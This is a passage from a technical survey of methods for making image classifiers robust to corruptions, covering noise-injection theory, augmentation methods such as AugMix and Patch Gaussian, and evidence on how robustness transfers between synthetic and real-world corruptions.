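The gradient $\nabla f$ lists how fast the output changes with each coordinate, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Now put this into the loss and average over the noise. Terms with a single $\xi_i$ average to zero, and each $\xi_i^2$ averages to $\sigma^2$, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\left[\tfrac12\big(f(x+\xi)-t\big)^2\right]\approx\tfrac12\big(f(x)-t\big)^2+\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\|\nabla f(x)\|^2+\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\big(f(x)-t\big)\,\mathrm{tr}\,H$$

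(Bishop's printed formula has half this coefficient on the last term, but the result does not depend on it.)

The last term drops out at the end of training. A flexible model with plenty of data ends up predicting roughly the average target for each input, so $f(x)-t$ averages to zero apart from an error proportional to $\sigma^2$. That error becomes negligible when multiplied by the $\sigma^2$ in front. This leaves the ordinary loss plus $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\|\nabla f\|^2$, so training with noise favours models whose output changes slowly around the training examples. Bishop pointed out that one could also minimise the penalised loss directly, without adding noise. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) likewise derives a penalty on first derivatives.

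Classifiers usually train with a different loss, cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. For an output probability $y$, Bishop's penalty becomes $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\|\nabla y\|^2/\big(y(1-y)\big)$. If the model computes $y$ from a raw score $a$ with the logistic function, this equals $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\,y(1-y)\|\nabla a\|^2$. For a given gradient of the score, the penalty is largest at the decision boundary, $y=\tfrac12$.

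A linear model $f(x)=w\cdot x$ has gradient $w$ and no second derivatives, so the calculation is exact for noise of any strength:

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\left[\tfrac12\big(w\cdot(x+\xi)-t\big)^2\right]=\tfrac12\big(w\cdot x-t\big)^2+\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\|w\|^2$$

This is ridge regression, a standard method that keeps weights small by penalising their squares. Without the factor of ½ in the loss, the penalty is the noise variance times the sum of the squared weights. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) gives the same formula, summed over the training examples.

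Suppose a linear model predicts the temperature of a room from two identical thermometers. On clean data, using only the first thermometer (weights 1 and 0) works as well as averaging the two (weights ½ and ½). But the squared weights sum to 1 in the first case and ½ in the second, so training with noise favours the average, with both weights shrunk slightly. Averaging halves the variance of the prediction error if each thermometer has its own random error, but it doesn't reduce the error if sunlight warms both thermometers by a degree.

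### Where the approximation stops holding

The derivation holds only if the noise is weak enough that the gradient and second derivatives describe the model well over the whole region the noise reaches. Suppose, for instance, that the output jumps from 0 to 1 at a distance of 0.3 from a training example and is flat everywhere else. The gradient at the example is zero, so Bishop's formula gives no penalty. But noise with $\sigma=0.5$ carries the input across the jump 27% of the time, so real noise injection would penalise the model heavily.

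Clipping also breaks the assumptions. A white pixel has the value 1 and can only get darker, so at $\sigma=0.5$ the noise there averages about −0.2 instead of zero. *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (2021) derives the effect of noise injection for a simplified network as the number of noisy copies grows without bound. In that limit, it amounts to a weighted ridge penalty plus a change in the activation function, which each unit applies to its input. No comparable formula covers a deep image network under strong noise, so engineers have to find a good $\sigma$ by experiment.

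### Gaussian noise at the right strength

Before 2020, experiments disagreed on whether training with Gaussian noise helps against anything except noise. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found that it does if the noise's standard deviation $\sigma$ is well chosen. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it for another 30 to 90 passes through the data. They added noise to half of the images in each batch and left the rest clean to preserve accuracy on clean images. They tried several values of $\sigma$, as well as mixtures of values, and found that a single value of 0.5, which is very strong noise for pixels between 0 and 1, worked best.

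Average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, and clean accuracy hardly changed (76.1% to 75.9%). However, three of the 15 test corruptions are themselves pixel noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse). Accuracy on the other 12 rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, so about 60% of the overall gain came from the three noise types.

The remaining gain was uneven. Accuracy rose from 27% to 38% under glass blur, from 45% to 55% on pixelated images and from 53% to 62% under JPEG compression. It did not improve under reduced contrast, and it fell from 46% to 44% in fog.

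Rusak and colleagues also chose $\sigma$ by looking at accuracy on ImageNet-C, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. Their network trained with speckle noise, which the benchmark reserves for tuning, is a stricter comparison and reached 46.4% on the full benchmark.

Rusak and colleagues give several reasons why earlier attempts did worse. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues found no benefit for unseen corruptions, but they trained with far stronger corruptions. Ford and colleagues trained a different network, InceptionV3, from scratch, added noise to every image, and drew $\sigma$ at random between zero and a maximum. Their network's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose only from 38.8% to 42.7%. With the same architecture and $\sigma=0.4$, Rusak and colleagues raised accuracy from 41.6% to 49.5%.

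This comparison changes several things at once, so it does not show which ones mattered. There is some separate evidence on two of them. Training ResNet-50 from scratch with noise gave worse results than continuing from a trained network. Mixing five noise strengths gave 45.2% on the 12 other corruptions, against 47.1% for the single strength. Leaving half the batch clean plausibly helps, but this has not been tested separately.

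### A generator that learns the most confusing noise

Gaussian noise is convenient, but it may not be the noise that a classifier finds hardest. Rusak and colleagues therefore trained a second, very small network, the generator, to produce harder noise. It takes Gaussian random numbers and transforms them separately at each pixel. They then rescale the result to a fixed length $\varepsilon$ and add it to the image. If $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights, $\phi$ for the generator's and $L$ for the loss, the two networks play a game:

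$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(\mathrm{clip}(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\Big],\qquad\|\delta\|=\varepsilon$$

The generator adjusts $\phi$ to raise the classifier's loss, and the classifier adjusts $\theta$ to lower it. The generator can learn a harmful noise distribution, but it cannot fit the noise to any particular image because it never receives the image. Training against changes fitted to individual inputs is a different method with different side effects.

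The learned noise is much more harmful than Gaussian noise. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the median length of noise needed to cause an error was 39.0 for Gaussian noise and about 16 for learned noise. Training with Gaussian noise roughly doubled both figures, to 74.8 and 31.8. Rusak and colleagues' method, adversarial noise training, raised them to 136.7 and 95.4.

In such games, the classifier can forget old noise as it adapts to new noise. To prevent this, 30% of each batch gets noise from the current generator, 20% gets noise from stored earlier versions, and half stays clean. A new generator also replaces the old one three times in every pass through the data. Without the stored versions, accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 51.1% to 48.9%.

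On the 12 non-noise corruptions, this more complex method beat plain Gaussian noise by only 0.6 percentage points (47.7% against 47.1%). A variant in which the generator can also coordinate neighbouring pixels produced noise that looked more like flakes and raised accuracy in snow from 36% to 39%, but did not improve the average. Combining that variant with stylised images, which are copies of the training pictures with altered textures, gave the best result on the 12 corruptions, 50.6%, but lowered clean accuracy by two points.

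### AugMix, Patch Gaussian and DeepAugment

Other methods train on a wide variety of altered images, in the hope that the variety prepares a network for alterations that were not in its training data. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis, 2021) describes the best known of these methods, AugMix. It builds several chains of simple edits, each with a random number of steps. The edits include rotating, shearing and shifting the picture, reducing the number of colour levels (posterising), inverting bright pixels, and stretching the contrast automatically. AugMix then blends the outputs of the chains with random weights, which produces a picture that looks odd but still shows the same object.

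For each clean image $x$, AugMix makes two such blends, $x_1$ and $x_2$. It then adds to the usual loss on $x$ a second term, a consistency loss, which measures how much the three predictions differ. Write $p$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the predicted probabilities and $\bar p$ for their average. The consistency loss is

$$\tfrac13\Big(D(p\,\|\,\bar p)+D(p_1\,\|\,\bar p)+D(p_2\,\|\,\bar p)\Big),\qquad D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_c p_c\log\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

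The consistency loss is zero when all three predictions agree. Suppose the network, in a task with two labels, gives "dog" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for the three versions. The loss is then 0.137. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, it is 0.007, about twenty times smaller. The network can therefore lower its loss a lot by making its predictions depend less on the edits.

Patch Gaussian is closer to plain noise injection. Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, add Gaussian noise only inside a randomly placed square. The rest of the picture stays sharp, so the network is less likely to learn to ignore fine detail altogether. They chose the size of the square and the strength of the noise by testing under Gaussian noise alone, while requiring a minimum accuracy on clean images, so unlike Rusak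 and colleagues, they did not tune on the benchmark they reported.

Rusak and colleagues compared the three approaches on ResNet-50. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with ImageNet-C split into three noise types and 12 other corruptions. The noise column averages the three noise results.

| Training | Clean images | Noise types | Other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 27 | 42.3 |
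| Patch Gaussian | 76.0 | 43 | 43.7 |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma=0.5$ | 75.9 | 58 | 47.1 |
| Adversarial noise training | 76.0 | 65 | 47.7 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 40 | 50.4 |

AugMix performs best on everything except noise, and it also improves clean accuracy. Its developers left out edits such as brightness and sharpness to keep the training edits separate from the test corruptions, but some overlap remains. Rusak and colleagues point out that a posterised image looks much like one with heavy JPEG compression, and the automatic contrast edits also have something in common with the contrast corruption.

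AugMix's advantage depends heavily on how the network is trained. The AugMix network that Rusak and colleagues downloaded from its developers had an mCE of 65, against 77 for an ordinary ResNet-50. In a 2026 comparison in *Suppress and Diversify*, by Yang, Shi and colleagues, AugMix lowered mCE from 76.7 to 72.8, about a third of the improvement Rusak and colleagues found. AugMix also roughly triples the computation, because the network processes three versions of every image at each training step.

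Patch Gaussian takes almost no computation, but its results are mixed. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs, Lopes and colleagues used it to improve both robustness and clean accuracy, which rose from 96.2% to 96.6%. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 76.4% to 76.0%, although the paper is titled "Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation". The same network's mCE, calculated without the noise corruptions, improved from 76.3 to 73.6, while adding noise to the whole image lowered it only to 75.4. The larger ResNet-200 improved more, from 68.6 to 63.4, with no loss of clean accuracy.

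DeepAugment creates varied training images with a second neural network that takes an image and returns an image. While a picture passes through the network, DeepAugment disturbs the network's internal values, for example by setting some to zero, reversing their sign or transposing them. The output is a distorted picture of the same object. This requires running the training images through an extra network, but an engineer can do that once and store the results. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis observe that AugMix and DeepAugment still have difficulty with some noise and blur.

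Their own method fills part of that gap by applying a consistency loss to Gaussian noise. It compares the prediction for a clean image with predictions for noisy copies, each with its own $\sigma$ drawn uniformly between zero and a maximum $\sigma_{\max}$. For weak noise this again amounts to a gradient penalty, here

$$\frac{\sigma_{\max}^2}{6}\sum_c p_c(x)\,\|\nabla_x\log p_c(x)\|^2$$

which is Bishop's idea applied to the predicted probabilities. They report that adding this to diverse augmentation improved accuracy over the best earlier methods by 3.7% across all the common corruptions. The two kinds of training complement each other, as the table would suggest.

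### Repairing attention for a known corruption

Engineers can compute a heat map of the regions in a picture that count most towards a given label in an image network. Corrupting the picture often shifts or breaks up these regions. In *AR2*, Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025) train a network to keep its heat maps the same when an image is corrupted. They freeze a copy of the original network and use its heat maps for clean images as the target. A second copy then learns to produce those maps for both the clean and corrupted versions of each image. This training alternates with ordinary training on clean and corrupted images, which restores accuracy.

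AR2 achieved an mCE of 54.0 on ImageNet-C, compared with 64.1 for AugMix, but the two results are not directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues trained 15 separate networks, one for each corruption in the benchmark, and tested each only on its own corruption. The AugMix result came from a single network trained on none of these corruptions. To use AR2 in a camera, an engineer would have to know which corruption to expect and choose the matching network. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the drawback of needing separate networks and the problem of corruptions they have no examples of.

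AR2's results are uneven. The network it repaired for Gaussian noise had a corruption error of 64 on that noise, while Rusak and colleagues had reached 46 with a single network for all corruptions. One possible reason is that AR2 reuses one stored corrupted copy of each ImageNet picture instead of generating fresh noise. Repairs did little harm on other corruptions. Of 210 pairings of a repaired ImageNet network with a corruption it had not trained on, 138 showed no loss or an improvement.

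### Robustness that appears early and fades

Other recent work changes how the network trains rather than the training images. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* follows a ResNet-18 through training and compares its internal values for clean and corrupted images. In the first layers, which respond to edges and textures, these values were most alike early in training and then became less similar. The proposed explanation is that these layers later learn fine details that help on clean images but are lost in corrupted ones.

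Two remedies follow from this. One freezes the first layers early in training while the rest of the network keeps learning. The other trains normally for a while, then resets the first layers to an earlier state and lets them change only slowly. Freezing raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5%, and resetting raised it to 43.1%. The test corruptions were not used in training, so these are gains on unseen corruptions. However, when combined with other training methods, resetting lowered clean accuracy by about two points in all five cases, and freezing did so in four.

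One of the paper's experiments casts doubt on the explanation. The researchers froze the first layers at different points, from the start of training to 40 passes through the data, and robustness fell slightly the later they froze them. Layers frozen at the start keep their random initial weights and never learn anything. If that works as well as freezing later, the benefit may come from restricting these layers rather than from preserving something robust they had learned.

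*Suppress and Diversify*, from largely the same team, keeps the most stable half of the filters in the first layers and replaces the rest with flipped, transposed or shuffled copies of the stable ones. It measures stability during the first few epochs (passes through the data) by comparing each filter's output for clean images with its output for altered ones. The extra work takes about a third of a second in a 38-minute epoch. Yang and colleagues report 42.7% on ImageNet-C for ResNet-50, and a fall in clean accuracy from 75.7% to 74.5%. They used the corrupted benchmarks only for testing, but the method also uses altered images to select filters, so how new the test corruptions are depends on how much they differ from those alterations.

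These gains of three to four points are modest. Gaussian noise raised the average for the same architecture by ten points, though much of that was on noise itself. The gains also shrink in actual bad weather. On ACDC, a set of driving scenes photographed in fog, rain or snow, or at night, freezing or resetting improved the average score of two segmentation models by 0.1 and 0.7 points. *Suppress and Diversify* improved one of six models by 3.8 points and made two slightly worse.

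### Starting from blurred images

Newborn babies see poorly, and their vision sharpens over months. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (Raj et al., 2025) trains networks in the same order, from blurred images to sharp ones. On CIFAR-10, training begins with 13 passes through heavily blurred images, continues with 27 passes at half the blur, and ends with 160 passes in which about a fifth of the images are still blurred, because otherwise the network loses its ability to handle blur.

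A ResNet-18's average error under corruption fell from 25.0% to 18.8%, while its clean error rose from 5.2% to 6.9%. The trade-off was worse on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where a ResNet-50's error fell by less than three points under corruption and rose by five on clean images.

The order of training seems to matter much less than the blur. When Raj and colleagues blurred 20% of the images throughout training, error on corrupted images was 18.0%, against 17.6% for the full schedule in the same comparison, and error on clean images was lower (6.2% against 6.6%). An engineer could get nearly all of the benefit from ordinary data augmentation. The reverse order did far worse, but most of the images were heavily blurred in the last 160 of its 200 passes, so it tested the amount of blur as much as the order.

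The network was trained on images with Gaussian blur. The test instead used defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur, so only its other 11 corruptions were clearly new to the network. Training improved the network's performance on several of those, including Gaussian and impulse noise, but worsened it under changed brightness and contrast.

### Noise inside the network

Training can also add noise at an inner layer. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) shape this noise to imitate a particular corruption. They feed clean and corrupted versions of the same images into a trained network and record the differences at one layer. From these they compute a covariance matrix $C$, which describes how much each internal value varies and which values vary together. They then freeze the network up to that layer, add Gaussian noise with covariance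 $C$, and retrain the later layers on clean images.

The experiment used a small network and Fashion-MNIST, a set of tiny greyscale pictures of clothes. Under strong motion blur, accuracy was 64% when the network was trained with noise shaped by motion blur, 29% with unshaped noise of the same strength and 30% with no noise. But in most of the tests, the noise was shaped by the same corruption that the network was then tested on. Noise shaped by a different natural corruption usually helped little or not at all.

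Bishop's derivation suggests why. If the noise has covariance $C$, the term $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$ becomes $\nabla f^{\top}C\,\nabla f$, where the gradient is now taken with respect to the values at the noisy layer. This penalises sensitivity only in the directions in which the chosen corruption moves those values, so training does nothing to reduce the network's sensitivity to corruptions that move them in other directions.

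## Why robustness to one noise rarely carries over to another

Training a network on one kind of noise can improve its performance on other kinds, make no difference, or make it worse. Much depends on whether the new noise affects the same image features as the old one, and on how closely it resembles anything in the training data.

### Leaving one noise out

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks from scratch to sort photographs into 16 everyday classes, such as dog, car and chair. They trained each network on a single corruption, such as blur, low contrast or pixel noise, and tested it on all the others as well. People did the same task in a laboratory, seeing each picture for a fifth of a second.

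Networks trained on a single corruption beat people by a wide margin on that corruption. On other corruptions, the training helped slightly in a few cases and hurt performance in others. The most striking failure involved two kinds of pixel noise that look much alike to a person, uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise (randomly chosen pixels turned black or white). A network trained on either one did little better than guessing on the other.

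Training on more types of corruption did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on every corruption except one of these pixel noises. Both networks reached high accuracy on all eight types in their training data but scored only 11 to 14% on the missing noise, where guessing gives 6.25%. A network trained specifically on that noise scored above 70%, so the pictures contained enough information to recognise the objects.

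Rusak and colleagues pointed out that Geirhos and colleagues had used far stronger noise than their own. Geirhos and colleagues also converted each picture to greyscale and cut its contrast to 30% before adding the uniform noise.

A similar experiment with less damaging noise had a very different result. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used CIFAR-10-C, which applies corruptions like those of ImageNet-C to the small photographs of CIFAR-10. For each of 13 corruptions, they trained a network on the others at the same severity and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy on impulse noise, which is much like salt-and-pepper noise, was 90%, compared with 54% for an ordinary network. The training data included two other pixel noises, shot and speckle. Accuracy on Gaussian blur rose from 73% to 94%, with defocus blur in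 the training data. Accuracy in fog stayed at about 90%.

The two studies also used different networks and datasets, so severity may not be the whole explanation. But robustness to one type of pixel noise can carry over to another, at least at levels where an ordinary network still gets many pictures right.

### The frequency account

Mathematically, a picture is a sum of striped patterns of light and dark. Wide stripes (low frequencies) make up the gradual changes in brightness across a scene, while narrow stripes (high frequencies) make up edges and fine texture. In natural images the low frequencies are much stronger. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it does the most damage to fine detail, where the picture's signal is weakest. Fog and reduced contrast mainly change the low frequencies.

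Networks can classify pictures from fine detail alone or from coarse structure alone. Yin and colleagues trained one network on ImageNet pictures stripped of their low frequencies, and it classified about half of them correctly from detail that is almost invisible to people. Another network scored above 30% on pictures reduced to blobs of colour. If noise in the training data hides the fine detail, a network learns to rely more on coarse structure. This helps against noise but makes the network more vulnerable to anything that disturbs that structure.

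To see how this can happen, suppose a linear classifier separates two equally common classes using a coarse cue and a fine cue, which are independent and normally distributed within each class. The class means differ by 10 on the coarse cue, with a standard deviation of 10 within each class, and by 1 on the fine cue, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best weight for each cue is the difference in means divided by the variance, which is 0.1 for the coarse cue and 4 for the fine one.

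Adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 to both cues during training barely changes the coarse variance, from 100 to 101, but raises the fine variance from 0.25 to 1.25, so the best weight for the fine cue drops from 4 to 0.8. This training lowers the error rate on noisy inputs from 29% to 25%, but raises it on clean inputs from 13% to 20%. If fog adds 10 to the coarse cue of every picture, the training also raises the error rate in fog from 15% to 29%, because the classifier now depends more on the coarse cue.

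Yin and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. On CIFAR-10-C, training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy from 68% to 92% on shot noise and from 54% to 83% on impulse noise. The same training lowered accuracy from 82% to 57% under reduced contrast and from 90% to 72% in fog. Neither loss is visible in the average over all corruptions, which rose from 77% to 83%.

To test the explanation more directly, they added one striped pattern at a time to the test pictures, always at the same overall strength. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Training with Gaussian noise made the network far more robust at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the lowest. They also calculated how much of each corruption $c$ lies at high frequencies:

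$$\frac{\|H(c(x)-x)\|^2}{\|c(x)-x\|^2}$$

Here $c(x)-x$ is the change the corruption makes to picture $x$, and $H$ is a filter that keeps only the high frequencies. Gaussian training tended to help more when this share was higher.

The size of the trade-off depends on how the network is trained. On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues' noise-trained network lost ten points in fog, while Rusak and colleagues' network lost two. This may be because Yin and colleagues added noise to every training image.

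One prediction of the frequency account also failed. If only frequency mattered, training with low-frequency noise should help in fog. Yin and colleagues created random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency and trained a network on it. The network became more robust to low-frequency stripes, but its accuracy in the densest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies with fairly little loss of accuracy, but not low ones, because so much of the content of natural images is at low frequencies. The random noise also lacked fog's cloud-like shapes, even though its frequencies matched.

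Training with contrast changes may prepare a network better for low-frequency corruptions. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) trained one network with Gaussian noise and blur to handle high-frequency corruptions and another with contrast changes to handle low-frequency ones, then averaged their predictions. They report better results on ImageNet-C and on driving images taken in real bad weather, with no loss on clean images.

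The high-frequency network is also trained with a penalty on differences between neighbouring values in its first layer, which smooths its response to noise. In a separate test on 100 ImageNet classes, adding this penalty to AugMix lowered the average error on corrupted images from 40.9% to 35.9%, but raised the error on clean images from 11.8% to 14.8%. Saikia and colleagues pair the two networks to avoid such increases in clean-image error, but both networks must run on every image.

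Another option is to cover all frequencies in training. Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, added striped patterns of every frequency to the edits in AugMix. Average error on CIFAR-10-C fell from 10.9% to 9.9%. On a similar dataset with 100 classes, the only substantial losses at the highest severity were under reduced contrast and impulse noise. The loss on impulse noise is hard to explain by frequency, since the network had trained on patterns of every frequency. Soklaski and colleagues do not settle how reliable the frequency account is.

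### The similarity account

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, propose that editing training images helps against corruptions that look like the edits, even if different algorithms produce the two. In one experiment, they trained networks on images made by overlaying several edited copies of a picture, then tested them on motion blur. None of the edits was a blur, but networks trained on geometric edits did much better than one trained on clean images, while colour edits didn't help. Slightly shifted copies of a picture look like motion blur when overlaid.

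To measure such similarity, they use a network trained without any special augmentation. Write $h(x)$ for the values in its last hidden layer when the input is picture $x$. An edit or corruption $t$ changes these values, and the average change over many pictures describes what $t$ does:

$$F(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(t(x))-h(x)\big]$$

The minimal sample distance compares a training scheme $p_a$, which produces random edits, with a corruption $p_c$. From a large random sample $A$ of the scheme's edits, it takes the one closest to the average effect of the corruption:

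$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}(p_a,p_c)=\min_{a\in A}\big\|F(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[F(c)]\big\|$$

The minimum matters because a few relevant training examples can be enough to make a network robust. Suppose $F$ is a single number, the corruption lies at 10, and a scheme produces edits at 0 in 95% of cases and at 9 in the other 5%. The scheme's average is 0.45, which is 9.55 away from the corruption, but its minimal sample distance is only 1. Mintun and colleagues tested this with networks trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise in the training data fell, the distance between averages grew steadily, but error on impulse noise stayed low until that share was almost zero. The distance between averages would therefore have been a poor predictor of error.

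A broader test used all 512 subsets of nine common image edits as training schemes. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between minimal sample distance and error was above 0.6. Schemes that inverted some pixels (solarising) came closer to impulse noise, and schemes with sideways shifts came closer to motion blur. The correlation was poor for changes in brightness, perhaps because brightness varies so much between pictures that an average describes it badly.

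The measure also shows similarities that aren't obvious from the names. Glass blur, which swaps nearby pixels at random, is close by this measure to Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to part of the picture.

### New corruptions that differ from ImageNet-C

If similarity explains the gains on ImageNet-C, those gains should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and selected the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, including sparkles, a chequerboard that hides parts of the picture, and concentric waves. They set the severities so that an ordinary network would make about as many errors on the new set, ImageNet-C-bar, as on the old one. They fixed the selection method before looking at how any special training performed.

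The table shows ResNet-50's average error as a percentage and the reduction from the ordinary network's error in percentage points. AutoAugment is a set of image edits that an algorithm selected to improve accuracy on clean images.

| Training | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, ImageNet-C-bar | Reduction, ImageNet-C | Reduction, ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
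| Stylised images | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Adversarial noise training | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

All seven methods did worse on the new corruptions. Patch Gaussian, whose only edit is Gaussian noise, kept about an eighth of its advantage over ordinary training. AugMix, DeepAugment and the combination of the two kept more than half, probably because varied edits are more likely to include something similar to a new corruption. Mintun and colleagues also tested five models that do not get their robustness mainly from augmentation. Three did better on ImageNet-C-bar, by 2.3 to 3.4 points, and two did worse, by at most 1.1 points, so the new set was not simply harder.

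Stylised images fit the similarity account less well. They look unlike any corruption in ImageNet-C, yet they lost two thirds of their advantage. Mintun and colleagues suggest that they help mostly against high-frequency corruptions, which are less common in the new set. Explaining the results may require both frequency and similarity.

Ten corruptions are also a small sample. Every method did much better than ordinary training on one of the new noises, blue sample noise, which is similar in concept to impulse noise even though it is far from it on the distance measure. Without that noise and the chequerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for ordinary training. AugMix would still be ahead, at 54.3%. DeepAugment combined with AugMix lowered the error by 31 points on noise of a single frequency, but by only about two points on inverse sparkles.

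### Synthetic noise and naturally degraded images

All of these tests use synthetic corruptions. Two studies from 2020 came to opposite conclusions about whether the gains extend to natural images.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Models that are more accurate on the standard test set are usually more accurate on other test sets too, so the researchers fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts accuracy on a shifted test set from accuracy on the standard one. They define effective robustness as the amount by which a model beats this prediction:

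$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

Effective robustness is how much better a model scores on a shifted test set than is typical for models with the same standard accuracy. If models with 76% standard accuracy typically score 64% on the shifted set, a model that scores 76% and 67% has an effective robustness of three points. Effective robustness to synthetic corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original test set. Most methods for improving robustness gave little or no benefit on natural shifts. The exception was training on far more data, which helped in several cases.

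Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) disagreed in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and found that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix cut ResNet-50's error from 58.7% to 51.7% on the real photographs, and its average error from 65% to 45% on the four synthetic blurs of ImageNet-C. The improvement on real blur was therefore only about a third as large as on synthetic blur. AugMix alone reduced error by 11 points on synthetic blur and by 4 on real blur.

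Mintun and colleagues suggest that gains should carry over when the real images resemble the synthetic corruptions, which could reconcile the two studies because they used different real images. Synthetic blur looks like real blur, but ImageNetV2's photographs aren't degraded and differ from the originals in ways that are hard to specify, so there is no obvious reason for noise training to help. Taori and colleagues' result is therefore strong evidence against treating ImageNet-C as a measure of robustness to every distribution shift, but weak evidence about input noise. Hendrycks and colleagues also found no method that helped with every shift. When they tested classifiers of North American shop fronts on French ones, error rates roughly doubled whatever augmentation they used.

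More recently, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested segmentation models trained on Cityscapes. They compared each model's score on synthetically corrupted Cityscapes images with its score on the real bad-weather and night scenes of ACDC. The correlation was 0.759 for the average over all corruptions, and they conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models.

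Their results for single conditions vary much more. The correlation between synthetic and real scores was 0.867 for snow but only 0.349 for fog, and synthetic brightness correlated with real night at only 0.270. Synthetic fog scores therefore account for only about 12% of the variation in real fog scores. Synthetic frost, which overlays a semi-transparent picture of ice, predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, with a correlation of 0.680. These correlations use raw scores, and Taori and colleagues showed that better models tend to do better everywhere, so part of the overall correlation may have nothing to do with noise.

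An unsuitable synthetic test can also favour the wrong system. In *Failure or Drift?*, Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026) compared two neural-network systems, DPVO and DROID-SLAM, that work out a moving camera's path from its video. They used 115 corrupted versions of one recorded drive. DPVO was more accurate in 30 of 43 comparisons under simple image corruptions, but DROID-SLAM was more accurate in all 33 comparisons under corruptions that depend on the scene's geometry, such as fog that thickens with distance.

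On real drives in rain and in winter, DROID-SLAM was more accurate than DPVO, as it had been with synthetic rain and fog, each combined with a change of contrast. In the evening DPVO was more accurate by 10.85 metres, although DROID-SLAM had been more accurate by 5.51 metres under a synthetic change of brightness and contrast. Thomas and colleagues point out that such a change leaves out headlights, automatic exposure and the camera's own noise. However, they had only one real drive for each condition, and even on clean video the better system varied from route to route, so the reversal could be due to the route rather than the light.

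Training on synthetically varied images can worsen a model's performance on real ones. *Towards Robust Semantic Correspondence* (2025) covers models that match points between pictures of similar objects, such as the left ears of two cats. On naturally degraded pictures, the baseline model scored 62.75. AugMix lowered the score to 61.02 and AutoAugment lowered it to 57.53, while a variant of AugMix combined with geometric augmentation raised it to 64.34. Most of these differences are small, but they show that a method that works well for classifying pictures does not improve every task.

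*From Snow to Rain* (2026) argues that hand-designed edits such as those in AugMix cannot capture the full variety of natural conditions and often fail when the corruption is severe. It proposes a generative model that learns from real corrupted images how snow or rain changes a picture, and then produces training examples. This makes the training data more realistic, but engineers first need pictures of the specific noise, so the method cannot prepare a system for noise that nobody has foreseen.

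### Why general techniques are scarce

Nobody can train a network on every possible distortion because, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, the number of distortions is unlimited. This does not rule out general robustness. The number of possible photographs of dogs is also unlimited, yet networks learn to recognise dogs from a finite sample because new photographs resemble old ones. Mintun and colleagues' results suggest that networks generalise in the same way within a family of similar corruptions. They also found that adding many dissimilar edits to a training scheme lowers accuracy much less than adding a few similar ones raises it. A broad scheme could therefore cover many families with a modest loss of accuracy, though it would still offer little protection against a noise unlike anything in it.

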